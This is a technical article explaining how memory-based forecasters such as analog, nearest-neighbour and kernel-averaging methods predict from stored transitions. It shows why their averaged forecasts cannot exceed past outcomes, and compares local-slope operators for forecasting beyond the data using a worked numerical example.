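# Memory-based forecasters outside their data: how they fail and how to detect it

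## How a forecaster predicts from stored transitions

A memory-based forecaster predicts what a system will do next by looking up what followed similar states in the past. It does well when its records include many states similar to the current one. When the system enters a state unlike any on record, the forecaster still returns a number by averaging what followed dissimilar states, and the number alone doesn't show that the prediction is unreliable.

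Meteorologists, ecologists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers all forecast from stored transitions, under names such as analog forecasting, nearest-neighbour prediction, kernel regression and retrieval-augmented forecasting. The parts are nearly the same in each case. The model keeps a catalogue of transitions, each of which pairs a past state of the system with its successor, the state that came next. The query is the present state, from which the forecast starts. A distance function measures how far the query is from every stored state, and the closest stored states are its neighbours. The forecast is an average of the neighbours' successors, with more weight given to those of closer neighbours.

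A memory-based forecaster doesn't need equations for the system or a fitted model of its dynamics, and it can use a new transition as soon as it is stored. The user can inspect the past cases behind any forecast. The user must still choose how to describe a state and how to measure distance, and Chen and Shah (2018) point out in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* that a poor choice of either can make prediction impossible.

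### The weighted average

The usual formula is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson proposed separately in 1964. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th stored state, $y_i$ for its successor, $q$ for the query and $d(q, x_i)$ for the distance between query and stored state. With $n$ transitions in the catalogue, the forecast is

$$\hat{y}(q) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\big(d(q,x_i)/h\big)\, y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\big(d(q,x_i)/h\big)}$$

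Here $K$ is the kernel, a function that turns distance into a weight between 0 and 1, and $h$ is the bandwidth, the distance over which the weight falls off. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $K(s) = e^{-s^2/2}$. With this kernel, a stored state at the query has weight 1, a state one bandwidth away has weight 0.61, and a state three bandwidths away has weight 0.01. Dividing the weights by their sum makes them add up to 1.

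Averaging over the $k$ nearest neighbours is a special case. Take a kernel that equals 1 up to one bandwidth and 0 beyond it, and reset the bandwidth for each query to the distance of the $k$-th nearest stored state. Leaving ties aside, the $k$ closest transitions count equally, all others drop out, and the formula shrinks to

$$\hat{y}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_{(i)}$$

where $y_{(i)}$ is the successor of the $i$-th closest stored state.

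If the user keeps the flat kernel but fixes the bandwidth, there may be no stored state within range of the query. Both sums are then zero and the fraction is undefined, so Chen and Shah set the forecast to 0 by convention. Nearest-neighbour averaging avoids this problem because every query has $k$ nearest stored states, however far away they are. Chen and Shah trace the nearest-neighbour idea to Alhazen's early eleventh-century *Book of Optics*, which explains how people recognise objects. They note that his version, unlike the formula above, had an option to reject an object too different from everything seen before.

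The choice of $k$ and the choice of bandwidth involve the same trade-off. Successors contain noise, so a forecast from only one or two neighbours varies with the noise in their successors. Averaging over more neighbours reduces this noise but includes states farther from the query, whose successors may differ for reasons other than noise. When $k$ equals $n$, the forecast is the average of all successors and does not depend on the query.

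### Building a state from a single series

Many records consist of one number per time step: a yearly count of fish, an hourly electricity load. One number rarely settles what comes next. A pendulum passing through its lowest point may be swinging left or right, and its position alone does not tell which. Two successive positions do. Delay embedding generalises this trick. It stacks the most recent values of the series into a vector and treats the vector as the state:

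$$x_t = (Y_t,\; Y_{t-1},\; \ldots,\; Y_{t-E+1})$$

The number of stacked values, $E$, is the embedding dimension.

Results from the early 1980s, the best known of which is Takens' theorem, explain why closeness between such vectors can indicate similar dynamics. Under fairly general conditions, lagged values of one observed quantity recover the topology of the system's attractor, the set of states the system settles on after its initial transients die away. Two nearby delay vectors then come from two nearby full states, even though nobody observed the full states. If the system follows a continuous rule, nearby states have nearby successors, at least for a while.

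Without the lags, a forecaster can match the current state of the North Pacific to a very different one. A map of sea surface temperature there has about ten thousand grid points, but it leaves out the circulation and temperature at depth. *Analog Forecasting with Dynamics-Adapted Kernels* (Zhao and Giannakis, 2014) explains that very similar maps can therefore come from widely different states of the ocean and atmosphere. Matching sequences of maps is safer than matching single maps, since a sequence also carries information about where the system is heading.

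Delay embedding needs a deterministic rule underneath the noise and lags that capture what matters for the forecast. A description of the present is called Markovian if knowing more of the past would not improve the forecast. According to *Kernel Analog Forecasting* (2020), how to interpret any such forecast depends on how nearly the chosen variables meet this condition.

Edwards, Rogers and Holt (2024), in *Explaining empirical dynamic modelling using verbal, graphical and mathematical approaches*, work through an example with a simulated salmon population of 100 time steps. They first replace the population by its change from one step to the next, then define each state as a change paired with the one before it, so $E = 2$. To predict the change at time 40, they take the state at time 39 and search the rest of the series for its three nearest neighbours. These are the states at times 43,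 11 and 98, which are far apart in time. The prediction is the weighted average of their successors, the changes at times 44, 12 and 99, and it is close to the true value.

In this procedure, which ecologists call simplex projection, the $i$-th neighbour has weight $e^{-d_i/d_1}$ before normalisation, where $d_i$ is its distance from the query and $d_1$ is the distance of the closest neighbour. The closest neighbour therefore always has weight $e^{-1}$, about 0.37. The weights depend only on ratios of distances, so they stay the same if every neighbour is ten times as far away.

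To choose $E$, Edwards and colleagues repeat the exercise for every usable time and every $E$ up to 6, and keep the $E$ whose predictions correlate best with what happened. The best is $E = 3$, with a correlation of 0.83, against 0.70 for $E = 2$. These correlations are for changes in the population. For the population itself, which is what a fishery manager wants to know, they drop to 0.54 and 0.28. The transitions that count as past must also be chosen carefully, because some delay vectors near the query contain the value being predicted. A widely used software package includes these vectors by default, and including them changed the prediction at time 75 from 0.84 to 1.37.

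### A family of methods

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz introduced analog forecasting in 1969. In its original form, it finds the single past state most like the present one and uses what happened next as the forecast. Platzer and Chapron, in *The Effects of Unresolved Scales on Analogue Forecasting Ensembles*, connect the idea to Henri Poincaré's recurrence theorem, which states that certain systems almost surely return arbitrarily close to any state on their attractor. That return may take longer than the period the record covers. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, which discusses the El Niño that seemed about to begin in 2014, attributes the method's disappointing results to the scarcity of close enough past cases and the rapid growth of small differences.

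Ecologists call their branch of memory-based forecasting empirical dynamic modelling. It includes simplex projection and the S-map, which fits a weighted linear relation around the query instead of taking an average. Ecologists have applied these methods to fish such as cod, salmon and tuna, and to mosquitoes in French Polynesia.

Kernel analog forecasting replaces Lorenz's single match with a weighted ensemble of matches. Zhao and Giannakis compute the weights from delay vectors and give more weight to stored states that were moving in the same direction as the query. Their ensembles forecast a simple atmospheric model and the North Pacific in a full climate model significantly better than the single closest analog did.

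Machine-learning researchers have recently added the same lookup to trained networks. RAFT, from Han, Lee and colleagues' *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (2025), cuts the whole training series into windows, each paired with the stretch that followed. It subtracts each window's last value, finds the windows that correlate best with the current one, and averages their continuations with weights that rise steeply with the correlation. A trained linear layer then combines this average with the current window, so the final forecast is no longer a pure average of past outcomes. *Stationarity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (2026) sorts the many systems of this kind by whether they feed the retrieved material to the forecasting model as extra input or use it to correct a forecast the model has already made. *ECHO* (2026) notes that, in the simplest scheme that feeds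 it in as extra input, how much the material helps depends on the model that receives it. *Which Histories Matter for Time Series Forecasting?* (2026) describes another design, which treats the retrieved continuations as a probability distribution for the current query.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, a replay buffer already stores the transitions the agent has experienced, each with the action it took. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (2025) calls this buffer the simplest dynamics model: look up the closest state and action, and return the next state on file. In *Zero-shot World Models via Search in Memory*, Malato and Hautamäki (2025) used a similar lookup to build a world model, which simulates how an environment will respond to actions. A trained encoder compresses each frame of a video game into a short vector. To predict the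 next frame, their system retrieves the stored vectors closest to the current one, keeps those with the matching action, and estimates the next vector from the vectors that followed them. For a longer forecast, called a rollout, the system uses each predicted vector as the next query. Malato and Hautamäki expect trouble when the buffer holds nothing similar to the query, because the system can always sample a point from the retrieved vectors, whether or not that point is meaningful.

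### Data coverage and three ways to lose it

Unlike these methods, a global model, such as a linear regression or a neural network, fits one set of parameters for the whole state space and can then forecast without the training data. *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes trained parameters, which encode regularities, from an external memory, which keeps particular pieces of history that the model can look up. Far from the data, both kinds of model still give a forecast, but a global model's forecast comes from the shape of the fitted function there, while a memory-based forecaster has only its nearest stored cases to use.

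How good those cases are depends on data coverage, meaning how densely the catalogue samples the region around a state. Chen and Shah make this precise. Suppose a $k$-nearest-neighbour forecast should fall within $\varepsilon$ of the true expected successor with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Neighbours within a critical distance $h^*$ of the query are similar enough for this purpose. This distance is longer where successors change slowly from state to state and shorter where they change fast. Let $P$ be the probability that a newly recorded state lands within $h^*$ of the query. Up to constant factors, the number of transitions $n$ in the catalogue must then be at least $\frac{1}{P}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$, and $k$ should lie between $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ and $nP$. A catalogue of some hundreds or thousands of transitions may be enough if one recorded state in a hundred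 lands that close, but it needs millions if only one in a million does.

Chen and Shah concede that the smoothness on which $h^*$ depends is hard to estimate from real data, so the bound is more useful for explaining success than for predicting it. The bound also assumes that stored states are independent draws from one distribution and that the relation between states and their successors is fixed. Successive days of weather are not independent, and the relation may change.

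Coverage differs from both the support and the convex hull. The support is the set of states that the process generating the data can produce with positive probability density. The convex hull of the stored states is the set of all their weighted averages; for points on a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A state can belong to the support and still have almost no coverage. If states follow a normal distribution, every value is possible, but the nearest neighbours of a query far out in the tail will all be closer to the middle. A state can also lie inside the hull in a region with no data. If a river's records contain only droughts and floods, ordinary flow falls between the two clusters, with no stored state near it. Extrapolation, in the strict sense, means forecasting for a query outside the convex hull, but a forecaster can fail in much the same way inside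 the hull if there are no stored states near the query.

A forecaster can part company with its data in three situations, which call for different checks.

*The query lies outside the data.* The standard example is a heat wave hotter than any on record. The neighbours are the hottest days in the catalogue, all cooler than today. Users can detect the problem before they use the forecast by checking the distance from the query to its nearest stored state.

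A forecast can start from a state well covered by the data and still fail because the real system later moves outside it. For example, a lake may be at an ordinary level in early spring and rise past its historical maximum by June. The starting state has many close neighbours, so a distance check on it cannot detect the failure, which begins some steps into the rollout. Checking each predicted state may not help either. Each prediction is an average of past outcomes and cannot exceed the highest of them, so the predicted levels can stay within the familiar range while the lake rises above it.

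A forecaster can fail on a query that lies inside its data if the dynamics have changed. When a robot arm carries a heavy load, for example, the same joint angles and motor commands produce a different motion. The stored transitions still correctly record how the arm used to behave, but the closest neighbours may be the most misleading. Distance can't be used to detect this failure, because the query is close to the stored states. A remedy has to use the age or relevance of the transitions, or fresh observations of what follows. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses part of this problem by studying, with the learning procedure held fixed, which older transitions should stay available for training after the dynamics shift.

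### A running example

A small artificial system makes the arithmetic of these failures easy to follow. Its state is a single number, distance is the absolute difference between two numbers, and there is no noise. At each step the state grows by a tenth. The catalogue holds ten transitions:

| Stored state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 11 |

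The query is 15, and the rule that produced the ten transitions holds there too.

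## Why an average of past outcomes cannot exceed them

Since the rule still holds at 15, the true successor there is 16.5. The largest successor in the catalogue is 11. A weighted average of the ten successors cannot exceed 11, whatever the choice of neighbours, kernel or bandwidth, so every such forecast is at least 5.5 too low.

### The convex-hull bound

Write $w_i(q)$ for the normalised weight of the $i$-th transition, so that the forecast is $\hat{y}(q) = \sum_i w_i(q)\, y_i$. The weights sum to 1, and none is negative because the kernel never is. A weighted average of this kind lies in the convex hull of the successors by definition. When the successor is a single number, the proof takes one line. Let $M$ be the largest successor. Because the weights sum to 1, $M$ equals $\sum_i w_i(q) M$, and therefore

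$$M - \hat{y}(q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(q)\,(M - y_i) \;\geq\; 0$$

Every term on the right is a product of two non-negative numbers. The same step with the smallest successor gives a floor.

When the successor is a vector, the argument works in any direction $u$, since $u \cdot \hat{y}(q) = \sum_i w_i(q)\, u \cdot y_i$ cannot exceed the largest $u \cdot y_i$. The ceiling therefore applies to sums and differences of the forecast variables as well as to each variable. For example, an average of past rainfall maps cannot give a river basin more total rain than the largest basin total among those maps, and an average of past temperature maps cannot show a larger difference between two cities than the largest among those maps.

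The query affects only the weights, so the bound holds for every query. A better distance function or a trained encoder also changes only the weights. Adding a million transitions with states between 1 and 10 would leave the highest possible forecast at 11. If only $k$ neighbours receive weight, the range is narrower. For example, the three nearest neighbours of 15 have successors 8.8, 9.9 and 11, so the forecast must lie between 8.8 and 11.

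Some models that do not look like memory-based forecasters have the same upper limit. In *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, Allerbo and Schön (2026) write decision trees and random forests as the weighted average above. For a single tree, the kernel is 1 when a training case falls in the same leaf as the query and 0 otherwise. A random forest that predicts a number averages over many such trees, so it too cannot predict a value above the highest in its training data.

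The bound applies only to the mean forecast, so a prediction interval around that mean can extend past the highest successor. The forecast can also have a large error when the true successor lies inside the hull. Suppose the catalogue held only the transitions at 1 and 10. The stored state nearest to a query of 6 would be 10, so a one-neighbour forecast would be 11, while the true successor would be 6.6. That error of 4.4 is not much smaller than the error of 5.5 for a query of 15.

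An extreme query may also have an ordinary successor. An animal population that has outgrown its food supply may crash to a level seen many times before, and an average of past outcomes can reach that level. The bound guarantees an error only when the true successor lies outside the hull of the stored successors, which nobody can check before the outcome is known. Users can check beforehand whether the query lies in the hull of the stored *states*, but that does not tell them where the successor will be.

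The same limit protects users from absurd forecasts. An average of past rainfall is never negative, and an average of past prices never exceeds the highest of them, whereas a straight line extended far enough may predict negative rainfall or prices that grow without limit.

### What each method returns far from the data

How the weights change with distance determines which value inside the hull the forecaster returns. In the running example, any query above 8.5 has 8, 9 and 10 as its three nearest neighbours. The three-neighbour forecast is therefore 9.9 at 9, where it is correct, and also at 15 and 1,000. With states of several dimensions, the neighbours, and therefore the forecast, also stop changing once the query has moved far enough along a straight line.

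Simplex projection weights neighbours by $e^{-d_i/d_1}$, which slightly favours closer ones. With three neighbours, it forecasts about 10.05 for a query at 15. As the query moves farther out, the ratios of the distances approach 1 and the weights become equal, so the forecast falls towards 9.9 while the true successor rises.

A normalised Gaussian kernel behaves differently. Write $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the distances to the closest and second-closest stored states. The ratio of their weights is

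$$\frac{w_{(2)}}{w_{(1)}} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_2^2 - d_1^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

At 15, with a bandwidth of 1, the distances are 5 and 6 and the weight ratio is $e^{-5.5}$, or 0.004. Nearly all the weight falls on the transition at 10, and the forecast is about 11.0. The ratio shrinks as the query moves away because $d_2^2 - d_1^2 = (d_2 - d_1)(d_2 + d_1)$ keeps growing, even though $d_2 - d_1$ stays at 1. The average then depends almost entirely on the nearest transition, so it no longer cancels noise, and any error in that stored successor passes into the forecast.

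A wider bandwidth only delays the collapse. With a bandwidth of 5, the forecast rises from 8.6 for a query of 15 to 10.97 for a query of 100, where the true successor is 110, and it levels off at 11. With an infinite bandwidth, all ten transitions count equally for every query, so the forecast is always 6.05, the mean of all successors.

Other kernels have different limits, depending on how fast their tails fall. With the exponential kernel $K(s) = e^{-s}$, the ratio of two weights depends on the difference between the distances. In the running example, this difference is the same for every query beyond 10, so the forecast stays at the same weighted average, about 10.4 for a bandwidth of 1. With weights proportional to $1/d^2$, the ratio approaches 1 as the query moves farther away, and the forecast approaches the overall mean.

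With a kernel of finite reach, the formula becomes zero divided by zero once the query is far enough from every stored state. Chen and Shah's convention is to forecast 0 in that case, which in the running example is below every successor and so outside the successors' hull. An error message would be safer, because the user would then know that no stored state was in range.

A Gaussian kernel can produce the same error in software, although mathematically its weights never reach zero. Standard double-precision arithmetic rounds $e^{-s^2/2}$ to zero when $s$ exceeds about 39. A query of 50 with a bandwidth of 1 is 40 bandwidths from the nearest stored state, so a direct implementation fails. Programmers usually avoid the problem by subtracting the smallest squared distance from all the others before taking exponentials. This leaves the normalised weights unchanged and restores the forecast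 of 11, but it also removes the error that would have warned the user that the query was far from all the data.

Methods that do not normalise their weights escape the bound. Kernel ridge regression forecasts with

$$f(q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, K\big(d(q,x_i)/h\big)$$

and chooses the coefficients $\alpha_i$ so that $f$ matches the stored successors closely, with a penalty on large coefficients. The coefficients can be negative, and nothing makes the implied weights sum to 1. Take two stored states, 0 and 1, with successors 0 and 1, a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 and no penalty. At 1.5 the forecast is 1.08, which is higher than either successor. At 5 it is 0.0005, because every kernel value shrinks towards zero and the sum shrinks with them. In the running example the forecast at 15 is within 0.003 of zero.

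A Gaussian process, which treats the unknown rule as a random function, has a mean forecast of almost the same form. It adds a kernel sum to a prior mean that the user chooses, so the forecast returns to the prior mean far from the data. If the user sets the prior mean to the average successor, the forecast at 15 is about 6.05. The process also gives a variance, which grows as the forecast returns to the prior mean.

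You can't always tell from a method's name whether the bound applies. *Kernel-Based Prediction of Non-Markovian Time Series* (Gilani, Giannakis and Harlim, 2021) describes two ways to do kernel analog forecasting. Kernel smoothing averages the stored outcomes with non-negative weights that sum to 1, so its forecast stays inside their hull. The Nyström method combines a limited set of functions derived from the kernel, which can give some outcomes negative weight, so its forecast can fall outside the hull. Gilani and colleagues generally prefer the Nyström method when the state has few dimensions, and smoothing when it has many.

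The table compares the methods on the running example. The true successor is 16.5 at 15 and grows without limit.

| Method | Forecast at 15 | Limit as the query grows |
|---|---|---|
| Three nearest neighbours, equal weights | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Three nearest neighbours, simplex weights | 10.05 | 9.9 |
| Normalised Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 1 | 11.0 | 11 |
| Normalised Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 5 | 8.6 | 11 |
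| Normalised exponential kernel, bandwidth 1 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Normalised weights proportional to $1/d^2$ | 8.1 | 6.05 |
| Infinitely wide kernel | 6.05 | 6.05 |
| Flat kernel, bandwidth 1 | undefined | undefined |
| Kernel ridge regression, Gaussian, bandwidth 1 | 0.00 | 0 |

### Wind forecasts from aircraft measurements

Air traffic controllers need to know the wind at cruising altitude about half an hour ahead, and measurements at that height come from aircraft in flight. *Efficient Wind Speed Nowcasting with GPU-Accelerated Nearest Neighbors Algorithm* (Pannatier, Picatoste and Fleuret, 2021) presents a nearest-neighbour forecaster for this task and releases a data set of aircraft measurements. *Accurate Extrinsic Prediction of Physical Systems Using Transformers* (Pannatier, Matoba and Fleuret, 2022) uses the same data to compare the earlier kernel-averaging model, GKA, with several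 neural networks.

The record is divided into one-minute slices of 50 to 1,500 measurements each. A model receives one slice, called the context, and predicts the wind 30 minutes later at the places where aircraft measured it. GKA forecasts a weighted average of the winds in the context, with weights that a small neural network computes from distance and position. An analog forecaster averages successors, whereas GKA averages current measurements, but the same bound applies to both. Each wind has two horizontal components, so the hull of the winds in the context is a polygon in the plane, and GKA cannot forecast a wind outside it. If the wind strengthens steadily for a few hours, GKA's forecasts lag behind.

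Pannatier and colleagues state that on average 27% of the models' predictions lay outside the hull of the context, while all of GKA's forecasts necessarily lay inside it. This figure does not measure how often the true wind lay outside the hull, although a plotted example does show true winds there. True values probably fall outside the hull of a one-minute context more often than outside that of a catalogue of several years, because the context contains much less data.

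Comparing forecast errors is a way to check whether leaving the hull helped. With about 100,000 parameters per model, the root-mean-square error on validation data was 9.14 for GKA, 8.67 for a Transformer (a network built on attention), 9.23 for a graph network, and 10.20 for a neural process, which compresses the context into a single vector. In a later version of the work, an attention model that processes measurements and query positions together reached 7.98 with 20,000 parameters, about 13% below GKA at that size. GKA did quite well over short horizons but fell behind as the horizon grew. This fits the bound, since the wind has more time to leave the range of the context.

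The graph network and the neural process could also predict outside the hull, yet neither beat GKA. Predicting outside the hull helps only if the prediction moves in the right direction. The Transformer's 5% advantage over GKA does not isolate the effect of the bound, because the two models also differ in other ways.

Attention also computes averages with non-negative weights that sum to 1. A Transformer can still produce outputs outside the hull because it averages learned transformations of the measurements and passes the result through further layers. GKA averages the measured winds themselves and returns that average as the forecast.

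### Bias that begins before the data end

Averages start to go wrong while the query is still within the range of the stored states. Suppose successors change with slope $b$ in the neighbourhood of the query, and write $\bar{x}(q)$ for the weighted mean of the stored states, with the same weights as in the forecast. Without noise, the error is

$$\hat{y}(q) - y(q) = b\,\big(\bar{x}(q) - q\big)$$

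where $y(q)$ is the true successor. In the middle of evenly spaced data, neighbours above and below the query balance, $\bar{x}(q)$ equals $q$ and the error vanishes. Near the upper edge there are too few neighbours above the query, so $\bar{x}(q)$ falls below it.

In the running example, with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the forecast is too low by 0.02 at 8, by 0.14 at 9 and by 0.57 at 10. The query 10 is a stored state with successor 11, but the forecast there is 10.43 because all the other neighbours lie below 10. At the lower edge, the forecast is too high, by 0.57 at 1. The formula also covers queries beyond the edge. At 15, $\bar{x}(q)$ is almost exactly 10, so the error is 1.1 × (10 − 15) = −5.5.

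Narrowing the bandwidth reduces bias by a smaller proportion at the edge of the data than in the interior. For a smooth rule and dense, evenly spread data, halving the bandwidth cuts the edge bias roughly in half and the interior bias to about a quarter. A narrower bandwidth also leaves fewer neighbours to average out the noise.

The bias also occurs without a sharp edge, wherever stored states thin out in one direction. A query there has more neighbours on the crowded side, so $\bar{x}(q)$ shifts toward that side. For example, strong winds are less common than moderate ones, so the closest matches to a strong wind are mostly weaker. If successors rise with the state, forecasts are too low for rare high values and too high for rare low values.

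This bias appears in the analog ensemble, a method that corrects the output of a numerical weather model. The method uses a catalogue of past model forecasts, each paired with the observation for the time it predicted. Given a new model forecast, it finds the most similar past forecasts at the same lead time and uses their paired observations as the ensemble. The ensemble mean is therefore an average of past outcomes.

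*Improving the analog ensemble wind speed forecasts for rare events* (2019) examines the method with wind observations from more than 500 US stations. The ensemble underestimated winds in the upper tail of the forecast distribution, particularly when the training record was short. The underestimate grew as the predicted event became rarer in the record, as the error formula would suggest. A proposed correction significantly reduced this bias and, for winds above 10 metres per second, improved the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. The abstract does not give the size of these effects in metres per second.

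The correction itself has no fixed size, because it depends on the current forecast. Alessandrini (2023), in *Recent Developments of Machine Learning for Weather Forecasting*, writes it as

$$B = F_c - \overline{F}_{an}$$

where $F_c$ is the current model forecast and $\overline{F}_{an}$ is the mean of the past forecasts chosen as its analogs. The method adds $B$ to every member of the ensemble. If the model predicts 20 metres per second and its analogs average 16, every member rises by 4. For a common wind speed the analogs lie on both sides of the current forecast, and $B$ is close to zero.

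Alessandrini also shows the bias at the low end, in a map of solar radiation over the United States on 29 July 2018. The standard analog ensemble made the forecast too high in areas below 100 watts per square metre, and values below 50 disappeared from the map. The correction restored them and kept almost all of the method's improvement in average bias. One map is only an illustration, not a test, but it shows that average bias is a poor guide to rare events because they cover too little of the map to affect the average much.

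In the notation of the error formula, $B$ is $q - \bar{x}(q)$, where the query $q$ is the current model forecast. Adding $B$ removes the bias exactly when $b$ equals 1, that is, when observations rise one for one with forecasts. $B$ corrects too little if the slope is steeper and too much if it is shallower. For wind power, the slope can be far from 1, because a turbine's output rises steeply at moderate wind speeds and then levels off at its rated capacity.

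## Forecasting beyond the data with local slopes and rescaled histories

Alessandrini's correction $B$ assumes a slope of 1 between states and successors. Other methods assume a different slope or estimate one from the neighbours. Any nonzero slope lets the forecast fall outside the hull of the stored successors, but the catalogue holds no evidence on whether that slope continues there.

### Three operators

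*The Analog Data Assimilation* (Lguensat, Tandeo and colleagues, 2017) compares three "operators", or ways to turn neighbours into a forecast. As before, $\bar{x}$ is the weighted mean of the neighbours. We write $\bar{y}$ for the weighted mean of their successors.

The locally constant operator is the average discussed so far:

$$\hat{y}_{C} = \sum_i w_i\, y_i = \bar{y}$$

The locally incremental operator averages the neighbours' changes and adds the result to the query:

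$$\hat{y}_{I} = q + \sum_i w_i\,(y_i - x_i) = \bar{y} + (q - \bar{x})$$

The locally linear operator fits a weighted least-squares regression from neighbours to successors and evaluates it at the query. If the fitted slope is $S$, the forecast is

$$\hat{y}_{L} = \bar{y} + S\,(q - \bar{x})$$

In the running example, 8, 9 and 10 serve as equally weighted neighbours of 15. The constant forecast is 9.9. The neighbours grow by 0.9 on average, so the incremental forecast is 15.9. The regression has a slope of 1.1 and gives a forecast of 16.5, which is the true successor.

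Platzer, Yiou and colleagues point out in *Using local dynamics to explain analog forecasting of chaotic systems* (2020) that the constant and incremental operators are special cases of the linear one. A slope of 0 gives the constant operator, which assumes that the query and its neighbours have the same successor. A slope of 1 gives the incremental operator, which assumes that they change by the same amount. The linear operator assumes that successors keep changing with the state at the rate found among the neighbours. When the state has several variables, $S$ is a matrix and the identity matrix replaces 1.

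The incremental forecast can leave the hull because it starts from the query, which may itself lie outside. The linear operator leaves it by giving some successors negative weight. Its forecast at 15 is −2.67 × 8.8 + 0.33 × 9.9 + 3.33 × 11. These weights add up to 1, but the forecast is guaranteed to stay in the hull only if they are also non-negative. Meteorologists use weights of either sign in a method called constructed analogs, choosing them so that the weighted mean of past states is as close as possible to the present one. Platzer and colleagues cite a 2013 proof that this method is equivalent to the linear operator with equally weighted neighbours.

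### Lead time and the choice of operator

Platzer and colleagues derive the error of each operator for a deterministic system. Let $J$ be the matrix of true local slopes, whose entries give the change in each variable of the successor per unit change in each variable of the state. If the catalogue records the same dynamics that will carry the query forward, and the neighbours are close, the error is approximately

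$$\hat{y}(q) - y(q) \approx (J - S)(\bar{x} - q)$$

With $S = 0$, this is the error formula for averages. The linear operator estimates $J$, so the first-order term nearly vanishes and the remaining error comes from curvature. The curvature error grows with the square of the distance to the neighbours, so it is small where the data are dense and may be the largest part of the total error beyond the data.

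Over a very short lead time the state hardly changes, so $J$ is close to the identity and the incremental operator is nearly exact. The constant operator is inaccurate here because, for a forecast one second ahead, it returns the average of the neighbours instead of the query. Platzer and Chapron found a related fault in a noisy version of a well-known chaotic system, where an ensemble of plain successors spread too widely at very short lead times because the neighbours never coincide with the query.

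At long lead times, the incremental operator can do worse than a plain average. Suppose a July day reaches 42 °C, its neighbours averaged 38 °C, and the days six months after those neighbours averaged 5 °C. The incremental operator applies the neighbours' average drop of 33 °C to the current 42 °C and forecasts 9 °C for January. By then the extra four degrees will almost certainly have disappeared, so the plain average of 5 °C is the better forecast.

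Lguensat and colleagues tested all three operators on Lorenz-96, a chaotic model with 40 variables arranged in a ring. The linear operator gave the most accurate forecasts. They then combined each operator with data assimilation, which corrects forecasts as observations arrive, and supplied noisy observations of half the variables. With an ensemble Kalman filter, the root-mean-square error was 1.83 for the constant operator, 1.79 for the incremental one and 1.40 for the linear one. A particle filter reversed the order, with errors of 3.17, 4.22 and 4.46, but this ranking means little because the filter worked badly with every operator in 40 dimensions.

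Lguensat and colleagues recommend the incremental and linear operators for queries near or outside the boundary of the neighbours, and illustrate the advice with a sketch. Their forecasting test divided the simulated states at random into training and test sets, so the test states lay among the training states. Platzer and colleagues likewise tested only states on the attractor that their catalogue sampled. These experiments are good evidence for the linear operator inside the data, but the case for using it outside rests on the error formula, which assumes close neighbours.

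### One catalogue, two worlds

In a variant of the running example, states up to 10 still grow by a tenth, but every state above 10 is followed by 11, as in a reservoir whose spillway drains any excess. The ten stored transitions and all the forecasts stay the same.

| Operator | Forecast at 15 | Error if growth continues (truth 16.5) | Error if growth stops (truth 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally constant | 9.9 | −6.6 | −1.1 |
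| Locally incremental | 15.9 | −0.6 | +4.9 |
| Locally linear | 16.5 | 0 | +5.5 |

The best operator in one world is the worst in the other. A user might try to choose an operator by hiding the transition at 10 and predicting it from 7, 8 and 9. The constant operator then gives 8.8, the incremental operator 10.8 and the linear operator 11, which is correct in both worlds because they differ only above 10. Passing this test therefore does not show that the slope continues beyond the data. Such tests are still worth running, since a slope that fails near the edge of the data is unlikely to work beyond it.

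The repair is therefore an assumption that the stored data cannot test. The user needs either new observations above 10 or knowledge from outside the catalogue, such as the height of the spillway, to tell the two worlds apart. A limit on the slope would give a range of possible successors, but that limit would also be an assumption. Neural networks that extend their fitted function in nearly straight lines carry the same risk.

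A wrong slope causes larger errors in a rollout. Over five steps, the linear operator takes the state from 15 to 24.2, while the reservoir stays at 11 from the first step on and the constant operator stays at 9.9.

More data can replace the assumption if the system reaches extreme states often enough for someone to record them. Platzer, Naveau and colleagues tested this in *Analog data assimilation of 1D extremes*, using artificial data with heavy tails, where very large values occur far more often than under a normal distribution. They generated the catalogue and the test data from the same model. Analogs could forecast extreme events, but they needed a larger catalogue than ordinary events would suggest.

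This fits Chen and Shah's bound, which requires more transitions where states close to the query are rarer. Most users cannot enlarge their records like this, and Platzer and colleagues left forecasting extremes from a fixed-length catalogue to future work.

### Slopes that the neighbours cannot determine

Even when the true relation is a straight line, the linear operator has to estimate its slope from noisy successors. Outside the data, all the neighbours lie on one side of the query, and the forecast multiplies any error in the slope by the distance between the query and the neighbours' mean. If each successor in the running example contained independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the linear forecast at 15 would have a standard deviation of 0.43, compared with 0.06 for the constant and incremental forecasts. Fitting the line to all ten transitions would reduce the linear forecast's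 standard deviation to 0.11, but this is justified only if the relation is straight across the whole catalogue.

Lguensat and colleagues found the incremental operator the most robust to noise, perhaps because it does not estimate a slope that noise could distort.

With several variables, the neighbours may also lie almost on a line. Take four neighbours at the corners of a rectangle 2 units long and 0.02 units wide, with the same noise in their successors. The regression estimates the slope along the rectangle with a standard error of 0.05 and the slope across it with a standard error of 5. If the query lies half a unit to the side of the rectangle, uncertainty in the slope across it alone adds a typical error of 2.5 to the forecast.

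Platzer and colleagues ran into this problem in an eight-variable version of Lorenz-96. They used nine neighbours, the fewest that can determine eight slopes and an intercept. In one example, the estimated slope matrix had a root-mean-square error of 2.66. When they kept only the main directions in which the neighbours varied, enough to account for 95% of the variance, the error fell to 0.19. Predicting each variable from itself and the two variables on either side reduced the error to 0.095.

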